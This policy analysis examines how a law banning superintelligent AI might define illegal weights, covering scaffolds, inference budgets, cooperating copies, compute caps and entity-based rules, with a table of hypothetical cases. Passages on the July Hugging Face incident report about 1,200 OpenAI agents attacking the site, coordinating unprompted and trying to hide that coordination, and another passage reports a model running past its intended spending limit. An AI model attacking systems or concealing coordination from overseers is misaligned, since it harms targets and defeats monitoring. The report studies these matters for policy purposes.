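*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, includes an attempt-by-attempt record which suggests that the rise from two solutions to five owed at least as much to the budget as to repetition. Each of the three additional solutions cost more than $300. One came from the official run, where Epoch had metered Astra's spending at an older model's prices, which were about half the true ones. The model therefore kept working past the intended limit and disproved a conjecture at a cost of $405. Epoch then excluded that result. Counting it, the first attempt solved three problems, and about $200,000 of further attempts added two.

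Both of those took luck as well as money, since Astra solved each in only one of three attempts. It also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems and solved none. If those attempts were independent and equally promising, the true success rate would probably be below 1.7 per cent. Even at 1.7 per cent, an even chance of solving a given problem would take about 40 attempts. The failures therefore show that a few more tries would seldom have helped, but not that the problems were beyond these weights.

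Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Those solutions may have needed better weights, far more computing time or both.

An earlier episode shows how an ability can go unnoticed. After two users got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve an open problem from another Epoch collection, Epoch tried the problem on more models in its own scaffold. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three of them, each from a different company, could also solve it at least some of the time.

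### Many copies at once

Copies that exchange information can do more than repeat one another's attempts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating over several days through shared messages in the July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, puts the number of agents at about 1,200. Nobody had designed them to work as a team, and an evaluator who tested one copy in isolation would not have seen this coordination.

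Nobody tested whether a single agent with the same total computing time would have got as far, though, so the report doesn't show how much the number of copies added.

There is less controlled evidence. *WybeCoder* (2026), a paper on writing programs together with proofs that they are correct, tested a group of GPT-5 agents that divided a problem into parts and shared their progress. Up to about 1,200 calls to the model, giving one group more computing time worked better than starting a second, independent group. With agents that worked in sequence, a fresh start became the better choice after about 22 calls. Coordination therefore let the same weights make good use of about 50 times as much computing time. This evidence covers one system and one kind of task, in which a computer can check every intermediate result.

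Independent copies help less on some kinds of task. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget across separate attempts worked best on self-contained questions and worst on tasks where the model has to change a computer environment step by step. Large projects are usually more like the step-by-step tasks.

### Weights as the necessary ingredient

Defenders of a weights ban can reply that all of these gains depend on the weights. A scaffold does nothing without a model, and running many copies requires a model to copy. If officials destroy the weights file, no one can use it to build any of these systems.

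There is evidence that the weights matter a great deal. Epoch gave five models the same scaffold and budget, and four of them solved nothing. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) compared a small open model with a version fine-tuned for hacking exercises. A second attempt raised the original model's success rate from 2.0 to 3.0 per cent and the fine-tuned model's from 7.7 to 9.6 per cent. The fine-tuned model stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested, up to five, so repeated attempts within that range did not make up for weaker weights.

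The fact that a superintelligent system requires weights is a good argument for seizing them once officials know which ones are dangerous, but it doesn't help officials identify those weights. Electricity and processors are also necessary, and no one proposes to ban a processor because somebody could build a superintelligent system with it. The law can ban an ingredient outright when it has few lawful uses, but weights just below a legal limit would have a great many, in places such as hospitals and offices. Banning every file with dangerous potential would outlaw much of that work, while banning only files that are dangerous under an ordinary test would miss some of the potential. The necessity argument therefore supports controlling weights but doesn't answer the objection to testing them alone.

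### Whether scaffolds help weak models

Another reply is that a better scaffold may do little for a weak model, so a ban on strong weights would leave only models that nobody could improve very much. Research findings on this are mixed.

*Beyond the Model* (2026) compared elaborate harnesses with a minimal one on software repair. The OpenHands harness added 13.6 points to the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 points to that of its stronger successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, and the gain from another harness also shrank. This suggests that weaker models gain more. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek followed a different pattern. The paper's explanation is that models below some threshold of ability can't use a complex harness reliably, while very strong models hardly need one. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found that higher-scoring models varied less between harnesses on one measure of success,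 but this relationship almost disappeared when only full-credit results counted.

The decline occurs partly because a model that already solves most of a benchmark has little left to gain. But stronger models benefit more on harder tasks. In AISI's tests, newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did, and Davidson and colleagues noted that many techniques work only once a model is large enough.

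The strongest models that a ban still allows matter most, because they are closest to the limit. They are likely to be able to use a complex scaffold and to have plenty of room to improve on hard tasks. A low limit would make the reply stronger, because it would leave only models that fail with any scaffold. But people are developing scaffolds for weaker models too. *Mingbird* (2026) presents a harness designed to help small open models complete real tasks on an ordinary computer.

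A regulator can't assume that every new scaffold makes a model more dangerous, because some additions don't improve performance. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their agents helpers and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, even though neither had improved accuracy over a basic agent in an earlier benchmark.

### Hardware an inspector could see

The costs reported so far suggest that large gains don't need large amounts of inference compute, at least for a single run, so inspectors who look for the hardware may miss them. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. The most expensive of Astra's Erdős solutions cost $1,384 and took 84 hours.

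Much longer runs are still small by the standards of training. AISI cites a test in which a model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on rebuilding software that would take an engineer weeks. At about two operations per active parameter for each token, a model with 5 × 10^10 active parameters would need roughly

2 × 5 × 10^10 × 10^9 = 10^20 operations

for such a run, a millionth of a 10^26 training limit. Eight H100 processors working at a tenth of their top speed could finish it in about a day and a half. The estimate leaves out the extra work that long texts require, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds before inspectors looking for training runs noticed anything.

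A thousand runs of that length, however, would keep the same eight processors busy for about four years, or 1,000 processors busy for 12 days. Inspectors have some chance of finding an installation of that size. They would then have to work out what it was doing, because a data centre serving thousands of ordinary customers runs the same model on the same chips. The reply is therefore reasonable against an operation with thousands of agents working for months, but weak against one long run or a few dozen attempts.

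Cost will probably become a weaker barrier to getting more capability from the same weights. AISI expects falling prices per token to let more people afford larger token budgets, and the ARC-AGI-3 result shows that a better scaffold can cut the number of tokens a task needs.

### No known ceiling

No published result appears to set an upper bound on what a fixed set of weights can do across all scaffolds, budgets and numbers of copies. There may be no useful bound in principle, because a program with no trained weights can find any proof that exists if it has a perfect checker and unlimited time to try every possible string of symbols. Any bound would therefore have to assume a realistic computing budget.

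Gains from a larger budget can level off, but a plateau applies only to the conditions tested. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically flatten as a model reasons for longer, and all six models stopped improving on HealthBench within its usual budget. Sonnet 4.5 levelled off in AISI's simulated network attack, but a different scaffold might have taken it further. McFadyen and colleagues warn that weak gains in their study do not rule out larger ones with other tools or other ways of dividing the budget. If scores are still rising when the budget runs out, the result is only a lower bound on capability. On AISI's suite of hacking exercises, scores were still rising for all ten models at 50 million tokens.

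If each doubling of the token budget adds the same number of points, every further point costs more than the last, and at some stage nobody will pay for it. The same data are less reassuring when expressed as task length. Raising the budget twentyfold, from 2.5 to 50 million tokens, lengthened AISI's time horizon about sevenfold. If the pattern continued, another twentyfold increase, to a billion tokens, would lengthen it to about 98 hours and cost around $200 at AISI's average price. This extrapolates from two points in a single field, and the pattern could break well before a billion tokens.

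The gains from combining techniques are the least understood. Most studies change one factor at a time, and Davidson and colleagues considered it unclear how much several techniques could achieve together. They suggested a safety buffer, so that protective measures apply before a model reaches a dangerous level. The buffer would have to be at least as large as U, but measured values of U vary. U was about 36 points for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at its highest reasoning setting, 80 for the same weights at a lower setting, and almost nothing on HealthBench.

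## Definitions that add how the weights are run

A drafter who accepts that scaffolds, inference compute and extra copies matter can include them in the test for illegal weights, cap them separately, or attach the legal duties to whoever runs the weights instead of to the weights themselves. Bills, treaties and policy papers contain versions of these approaches, but no country has yet used one in a ban.

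### Testing weights at their best

The smallest change keeps weights as the legal object but requires examiners to test them with the best scaffold, budget and number of copies they can find. If L is the forbidden level and m is a safety margin, the weights are illegal when

best score found ≥ L − m

The margin allows for whatever the examiners failed to find. It resembles the safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues suggested, but this margin would help determine who goes to prison.

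Thorough testing reduces the margin needed. A margin as wide as the 80-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two harnesses would ban almost every existing model. But an examiner who had already tried the better harness would need a margin only for later inventions, though nobody knows how much those will add.

The "best available" standard also needs a date. Otherwise, a file could become illegal overnight because a stranger published a better scaffold. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* has wording that a drafter could adapt. It treats an improvement in a dangerous skill as "material" if a relevant expert would consider it meaningful on "evidence reasonably available at the relevant time". (The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced this British private member's bill, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.) A weights ban could also give holders a grace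 period to surrender files after the regulator publishes a new test.

The main drawback is that developers have a reason not to investigate whether their systems are dangerous. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a law triggered by dangerous properties would discourage developers from investigating and disclosing them, when the public relies on developers for most of what it knows. ControlAI's bill partly counters this. If a developer ignores the prescribed precautions and the lapse is relevant to the risk, the court will treat the developer as reckless unless there is evidence to the contrary. But the court must also consider any failure to act on test results, which cannot count against a developer that ran no tests.

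### What "easily modified" could mean

Sanders and Casar's summary of the 2026 US bill includes systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden capability, but it doesn't define "easily". Anthony Aguirre uses similar language in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, where a system has strong autonomy if it "can easily be made to perform" long, many-step tasks with little human oversight. He gives GPT-4 as an example of a system without strong autonomy. That example is open to argument, because by 2023 hobbyists were running GPT-4 in loops that let it plan and carry out tasks, though usually badly.

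Courts can apply a word like "readily" if they have something to measure. American courts have done so in gun law, which has faced the same problem. Federal law covers machine guns that "can be readily restored to shoot", and in 1973 an appeals court applied those words to a gun that needed about eight hours' work in a machine shop. A 2022 federal rule listed factors for judging what counts as "readily", including time, expertise, equipment and expense. The Supreme Court upheld the rule's application to some kits of gun parts in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), and noted that a person new to one kit had built a working gun from it in 21 minutes.

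A drafter could define an easy modification by the compute it requires. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty gives limits of 10^24 operations for training and 10^23 for post-training, and the smaller figure could serve as the boundary. Sixteen H100 processors running at half speed would reach it in about 146 days, at a cost of about $112,000 if each processor rents for $2 an hour. However, a limit on training compute would not cover the modifications that matter most here, because adding a scaffold or switching on a memory setting involves no training.

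Measuring the difficulty of a modification in money and time covers those changes, but these measures are less stable because prices fall and a task that takes a novice a year may take an expert a week. A statute could borrow patent law's "person skilled in the field" and define an easy modification as one that a competent engineer could complete within 30 days, for less than $1 million, using methods published before the alleged offence. The figures are arbitrary, but a developer could plan around them.

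The weak point is still proving that a model could easily be modified into a superintelligence. A firearms examiner can do the eight hours' work and fire the gun, but an examiner who modified the model to test this would have created what the law forbids. The case would therefore usually depend on experts' predictions.

### Caps on training and on speed

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes capping both the total computation used to build a model and the speed at which it runs. His starting figures are 10^27 operations and 10^20 operations per second. He includes speed because the most capable systems need large amounts of computation to run as well as to train.

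Besides the scarcity of advanced chips, he gives a diplomatic reason for hard limits: rival countries need to be able to check that nobody is cheating. Chips could confirm their location and connect only to approved chips. Inspectors would see how much computation the chips perform, but not anyone's models or data.

The *Appendixes* define what to count. For each output of an AI system, they include every computation that could have changed that output if its result had been different. This takes in data preparation, training, fine-tuning and, for a distilled model, the training of its teacher. The chain stops where a person has made a significant change to the input. If C₁ and C₂ are the totals behind two successive outputs and t is the time between them, the running speed is

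R = (C₂ − C₁) / t

For one model running steadily, R is roughly the speed of the computers it runs on. Copies that exchange messages can change one another's outputs, so their computation counts together. Copies that never communicate count separately. This is a better account of what makes many copies one system than any in the bills.

Aguirre does not count training trials that people judge to be failures and discard. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) agrees with him that teacher models should count, but warns that excluding discarded branches would let developers hide much of their work from oversight.

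The speed cap is very high. Aguirre equates 10^18 operations per second with roughly 1,000 H100 chips, so his cap allows about 100,000 of them. Suppose a model uses 5 × 10^10 parameters for each token, and a thousand copies each write 100 tokens a second. Together they perform

2 × 5 × 10^10 × 100 × 1,000 = 10^16 operations per second

which is one ten-thousandth of the cap. The estimate leaves out the work of reading long inputs, but even a hundredfold correction would leave the group far below the limit. A cap low enough to stop these thousand copies would equal about ten H100s at full speed, and many ordinary businesses would exceed it. MIRI goes nearly that low, since its treaty covers any cluster equivalent to 16 H100s.

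Aguirre designed the caps to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He accepts that a compute limit, unless quite low, is unlikely to stop less extreme but still disruptive systems. He proposes licensing and liability rules for those systems, with the strictest rules for those that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He also expects the caps to become harder to maintain, because they will apply to smaller clusters, and perhaps single processors, as chips get faster.

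### Weights as a trigger for duties on systems

A legislature could instead use the weights only to decide which systems to monitor. Once a set of weights exceeded a fairly low threshold, anyone who built a system from it would have to register the system, test it with its actual scaffold, report major changes and stay within a limit on the number of copies. The ban would apply to any system that reached the forbidden capability.

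US law treats pseudoephedrine similarly. People can lawfully buy this cold remedy, but pharmacies must record each sale and limit the quantity because some people make methamphetamine from it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a related approach, in which training one model with 10^26 operations, or with at least $100 million of computation, would bring all of a developer's risky activities under regulation. They consider it a possible intermediate step towards regulating companies. ControlAI's bill instead bans the system, but after a conviction the court must order the forfeiture of relevant weights, including partly trained ones and "any copy, derivative, or backup". The court must then order their destruction unless investigators need them as evidence. This remedy would cover the weights file itself, which an order to switch the system off would not.

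The drawback of this approach is that it puts duties on many people. Ball and Ramakrishnan use HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025, to show how rules on users can spread. It would have required impact assessments from many businesses that used AI in consequential decisions. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed one, because the platform's algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. Duties on every system built from listed weights could likewise fall on a hospital that uses a model to draft letters.

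The law would also have to define a major change. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it makes little sense to require disclosures at every minor tweak to a model's weights or scaffold. They are surely right, but the ARC-AGI-3 results came from two settings that an operator might well call minor.

### The developer as the legal object

Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor, wanted a basis for preventive regulation rather than a ban. Such regulation could range from public disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear power plants face. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one.

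Their case against model thresholds starts with OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024. It beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly used fewer than the 10^26 training operations that California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required for coverage. They add that frontier companies change more slowly than their models do. The law already regulates banks as companies, because a bank's conduct can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drugmaker's conduct seldom makes a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory.

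Some dangers also do not come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass a test on its own, but the two together might not. Rules about weights also would not apply if a company let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or failed to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

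Ball and Ramakrishnan address two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in banking and labour law, and that there are few frontier developers to watch. The second, which they find harder to answer, is that dangerous capabilities will spread to smaller developers. If the cost of a given capability fell sixfold each year, work that cost $1 billion would cost about $28 million two years later. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that strict rules on possessing powerful models might then be needed, but they doubt that these would work without close international coordination and fear that they would threaten personal liberty.

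A spending threshold determines who must obey a prohibition but not what they must refrain from doing. Congress could bar covered companies from taking any step likely to produce the forbidden capability, but "likely" would raise the same problems as "easily". It could instead forbid those companies to do any frontier research, which would be clear but far broader than a ban on superintelligence.

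### Five cases under six rules

The differences are easiest to see in hypothetical cases. We assume that the finished system exceeds human performance across most domains in every case except that of the stored model, whose abilities nobody has tested.

- Stored model: a large developer trains a model with 2 × 10^27 operations and keeps the file without ever running it.
- Strong scaffold: in a week, a 20-person firm builds a scaffold around open weights that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. Without it, the weights fall short of the forbidden level.
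- Thousand copies: a large developer runs a thousand cooperating copies of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. One copy alone falls short.
- Distilled student: a small company trains a model with 3 × 10^24 operations on the answers of a banned model that took 2 × 10^27.
- Changing weights: a large developer's system starts at 6 × 10^25 operations and keeps learning from its users, adding 5 × 10^23 a day.

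The weights-only rule bans creating or possessing weights trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold for the duties on systems is 10^25 operations. The entity rule bars companies that spend over $1 billion a year from taking steps likely to produce the banned capability. The verdicts below are this report's own analysis.

| Rule | Stored model | Strong scaffold | Thousand copies | Distilled student | Changing weights |
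|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Illegal | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Illegal after 80 days, if learning in use counts as training |
| Best elicitation | Unknown until tested | Illegal, if examiners find as good a scaffold | Illegal, if examiners test groups | Illegal | Illegal, but only a new test would show it |
| Easily modified | Unknown until tested | Illegal | Depends on cost | Illegal | Possibly illegal from the first day |
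| Paired caps | Illegal to train, perhaps not to keep | Lawful | Lawful | Illegal | Lawful for about five years |
| Duties on systems | Listed, but no system to ban | Illegal | Illegal, if the copies count as one system | Illegal, but too small to trigger registration or tests | Illegal once a required test shows it |
| Entity | Probably illegal | Lawful | Probably illegal | Lawful | Probably illegal |

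The weights-only rule has a clear advantage for the stored model because the prosecutor needs only the training logs, whereas both capability rules require somebody to run a model that may be extremely dangerous. Under the paired caps, the developer broke the law by training the model. But the *Appendixes* prohibit training and deployment, so a thief who stored the file and never ran it might commit no offence.

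Under the best-elicitation and easy-modification rules, the weights themselves become illegal once the firm uses its strong scaffold to show what they can do. Thousands of people who downloaded the same open weights for harmless purposes would then possess a banned file. Duties on systems avoid this problem because only the firm has built the banned system, while the entity rule does not cover even the firm.

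If an operator runs a thousand copies of the same weights, it is unclear whether they count as one system. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their coordination in the July attack on Hugging Face. An operator could therefore register a thousand separate systems in good faith without knowing that they had begun to work together. A duty to monitor communication between copies would be more useful than a register. Under the easy-modification rule, the weights' legality depends on whether running a thousand copies costs less than the statutory limit, so the same weights could become illegal when rental prices fell.

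The paired caps cover the distilled student because Aguirre counts the teacher's training toward the student's total, which comes to about 2.003 × 10^27 operations. Counting this way can also produce odd results, since a teacher trained with 9.98 × 10^26 operations would be lawful but a student that added 3 × 10^24 would be illegal, even if it were much weaker. The best-elicitation rule does not depend on the student's origin and gives a more sensible result, if the regulator knows the student exists. The ban that accompanies duties on systems would also cover the student, but the student's weights fall below the 10^25 trigger, so the company would not have to register or test it.

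A system that keeps learning while in use has no final checkpoint. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether training compute should then include all the computation used to run the model, and warn that the count would no longer separate strong models from weak ones. If only the computation used for learning counts, the invented system passes 10^26 operations on day 80 and Aguirre's 10^27 after about 1,880 days. A capability test on day 30 would measure weights that no longer existed on day 31. Repeated tests would help, as would requiring the system to stop learning until it has passed the next test.

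### What breadth costs

The broader rules catch more of these systems, but it is less clear what they prohibit. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences based on past crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another", because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was. A test of what weights could do with some future scaffold invites a similar challenge, while a compute cap does not. The law could reduce the uncertainty by letting developers ask the regulator for a binding ruling before they train or release a model.

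MIRI's treaty is clear because its *Article II* (If Anyone Builds It) presumes that any unauthorised AI development above the treaty's limits is aimed at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended. But the treaty also burdens lawful work such as the small Japanese model LLM-jp-4, which took about 5.4 × 10^23 operations to train. That is more than half of the treaty's training limit and 54 times the level at which monitoring begins. Aguirre's limit is a thousand times higher than the treaty's training limit and would affect almost no one, not even the builders of the strong scaffold and the thousand copies.

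The Center for Data Innovation notes that the EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and lets the European Commission amend the thresholds. This flexibility keeps a regulatory law up to date, but in a ban it would raise the forbidden level each time a stronger model appeared.

Inspection also becomes more intrusive. Aguirre's caps need readings from chips, and inspection under an entity rule can start with company accounts, but examiners need almost everything the developer has to find a model's best performance. The 2025 Senate bill, as congress.wiki reproduces it, requires developers to supply materials including source code, training data, weights, the interface engine and details of the architecture. Each copy of the weights that examiners hold is another that could be stolen. Duties on systems would also take inspectors into the hospitals,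 banks and software firms that use listed weights, where they would see patients' and customers' data.

Attaching milder penalties to the broader rules is one way to limit these drawbacks. ControlAI's bill does this in part. A developer that neglects the prescribed precautions faces a fine, while recklessly developing superintelligence is an offence for which an individual can receive a life sentence. But a life sentence is also the maximum for anyone who intentionally pursues AI that can carry out AI research with substantial autonomy, even if no superintelligent system results.
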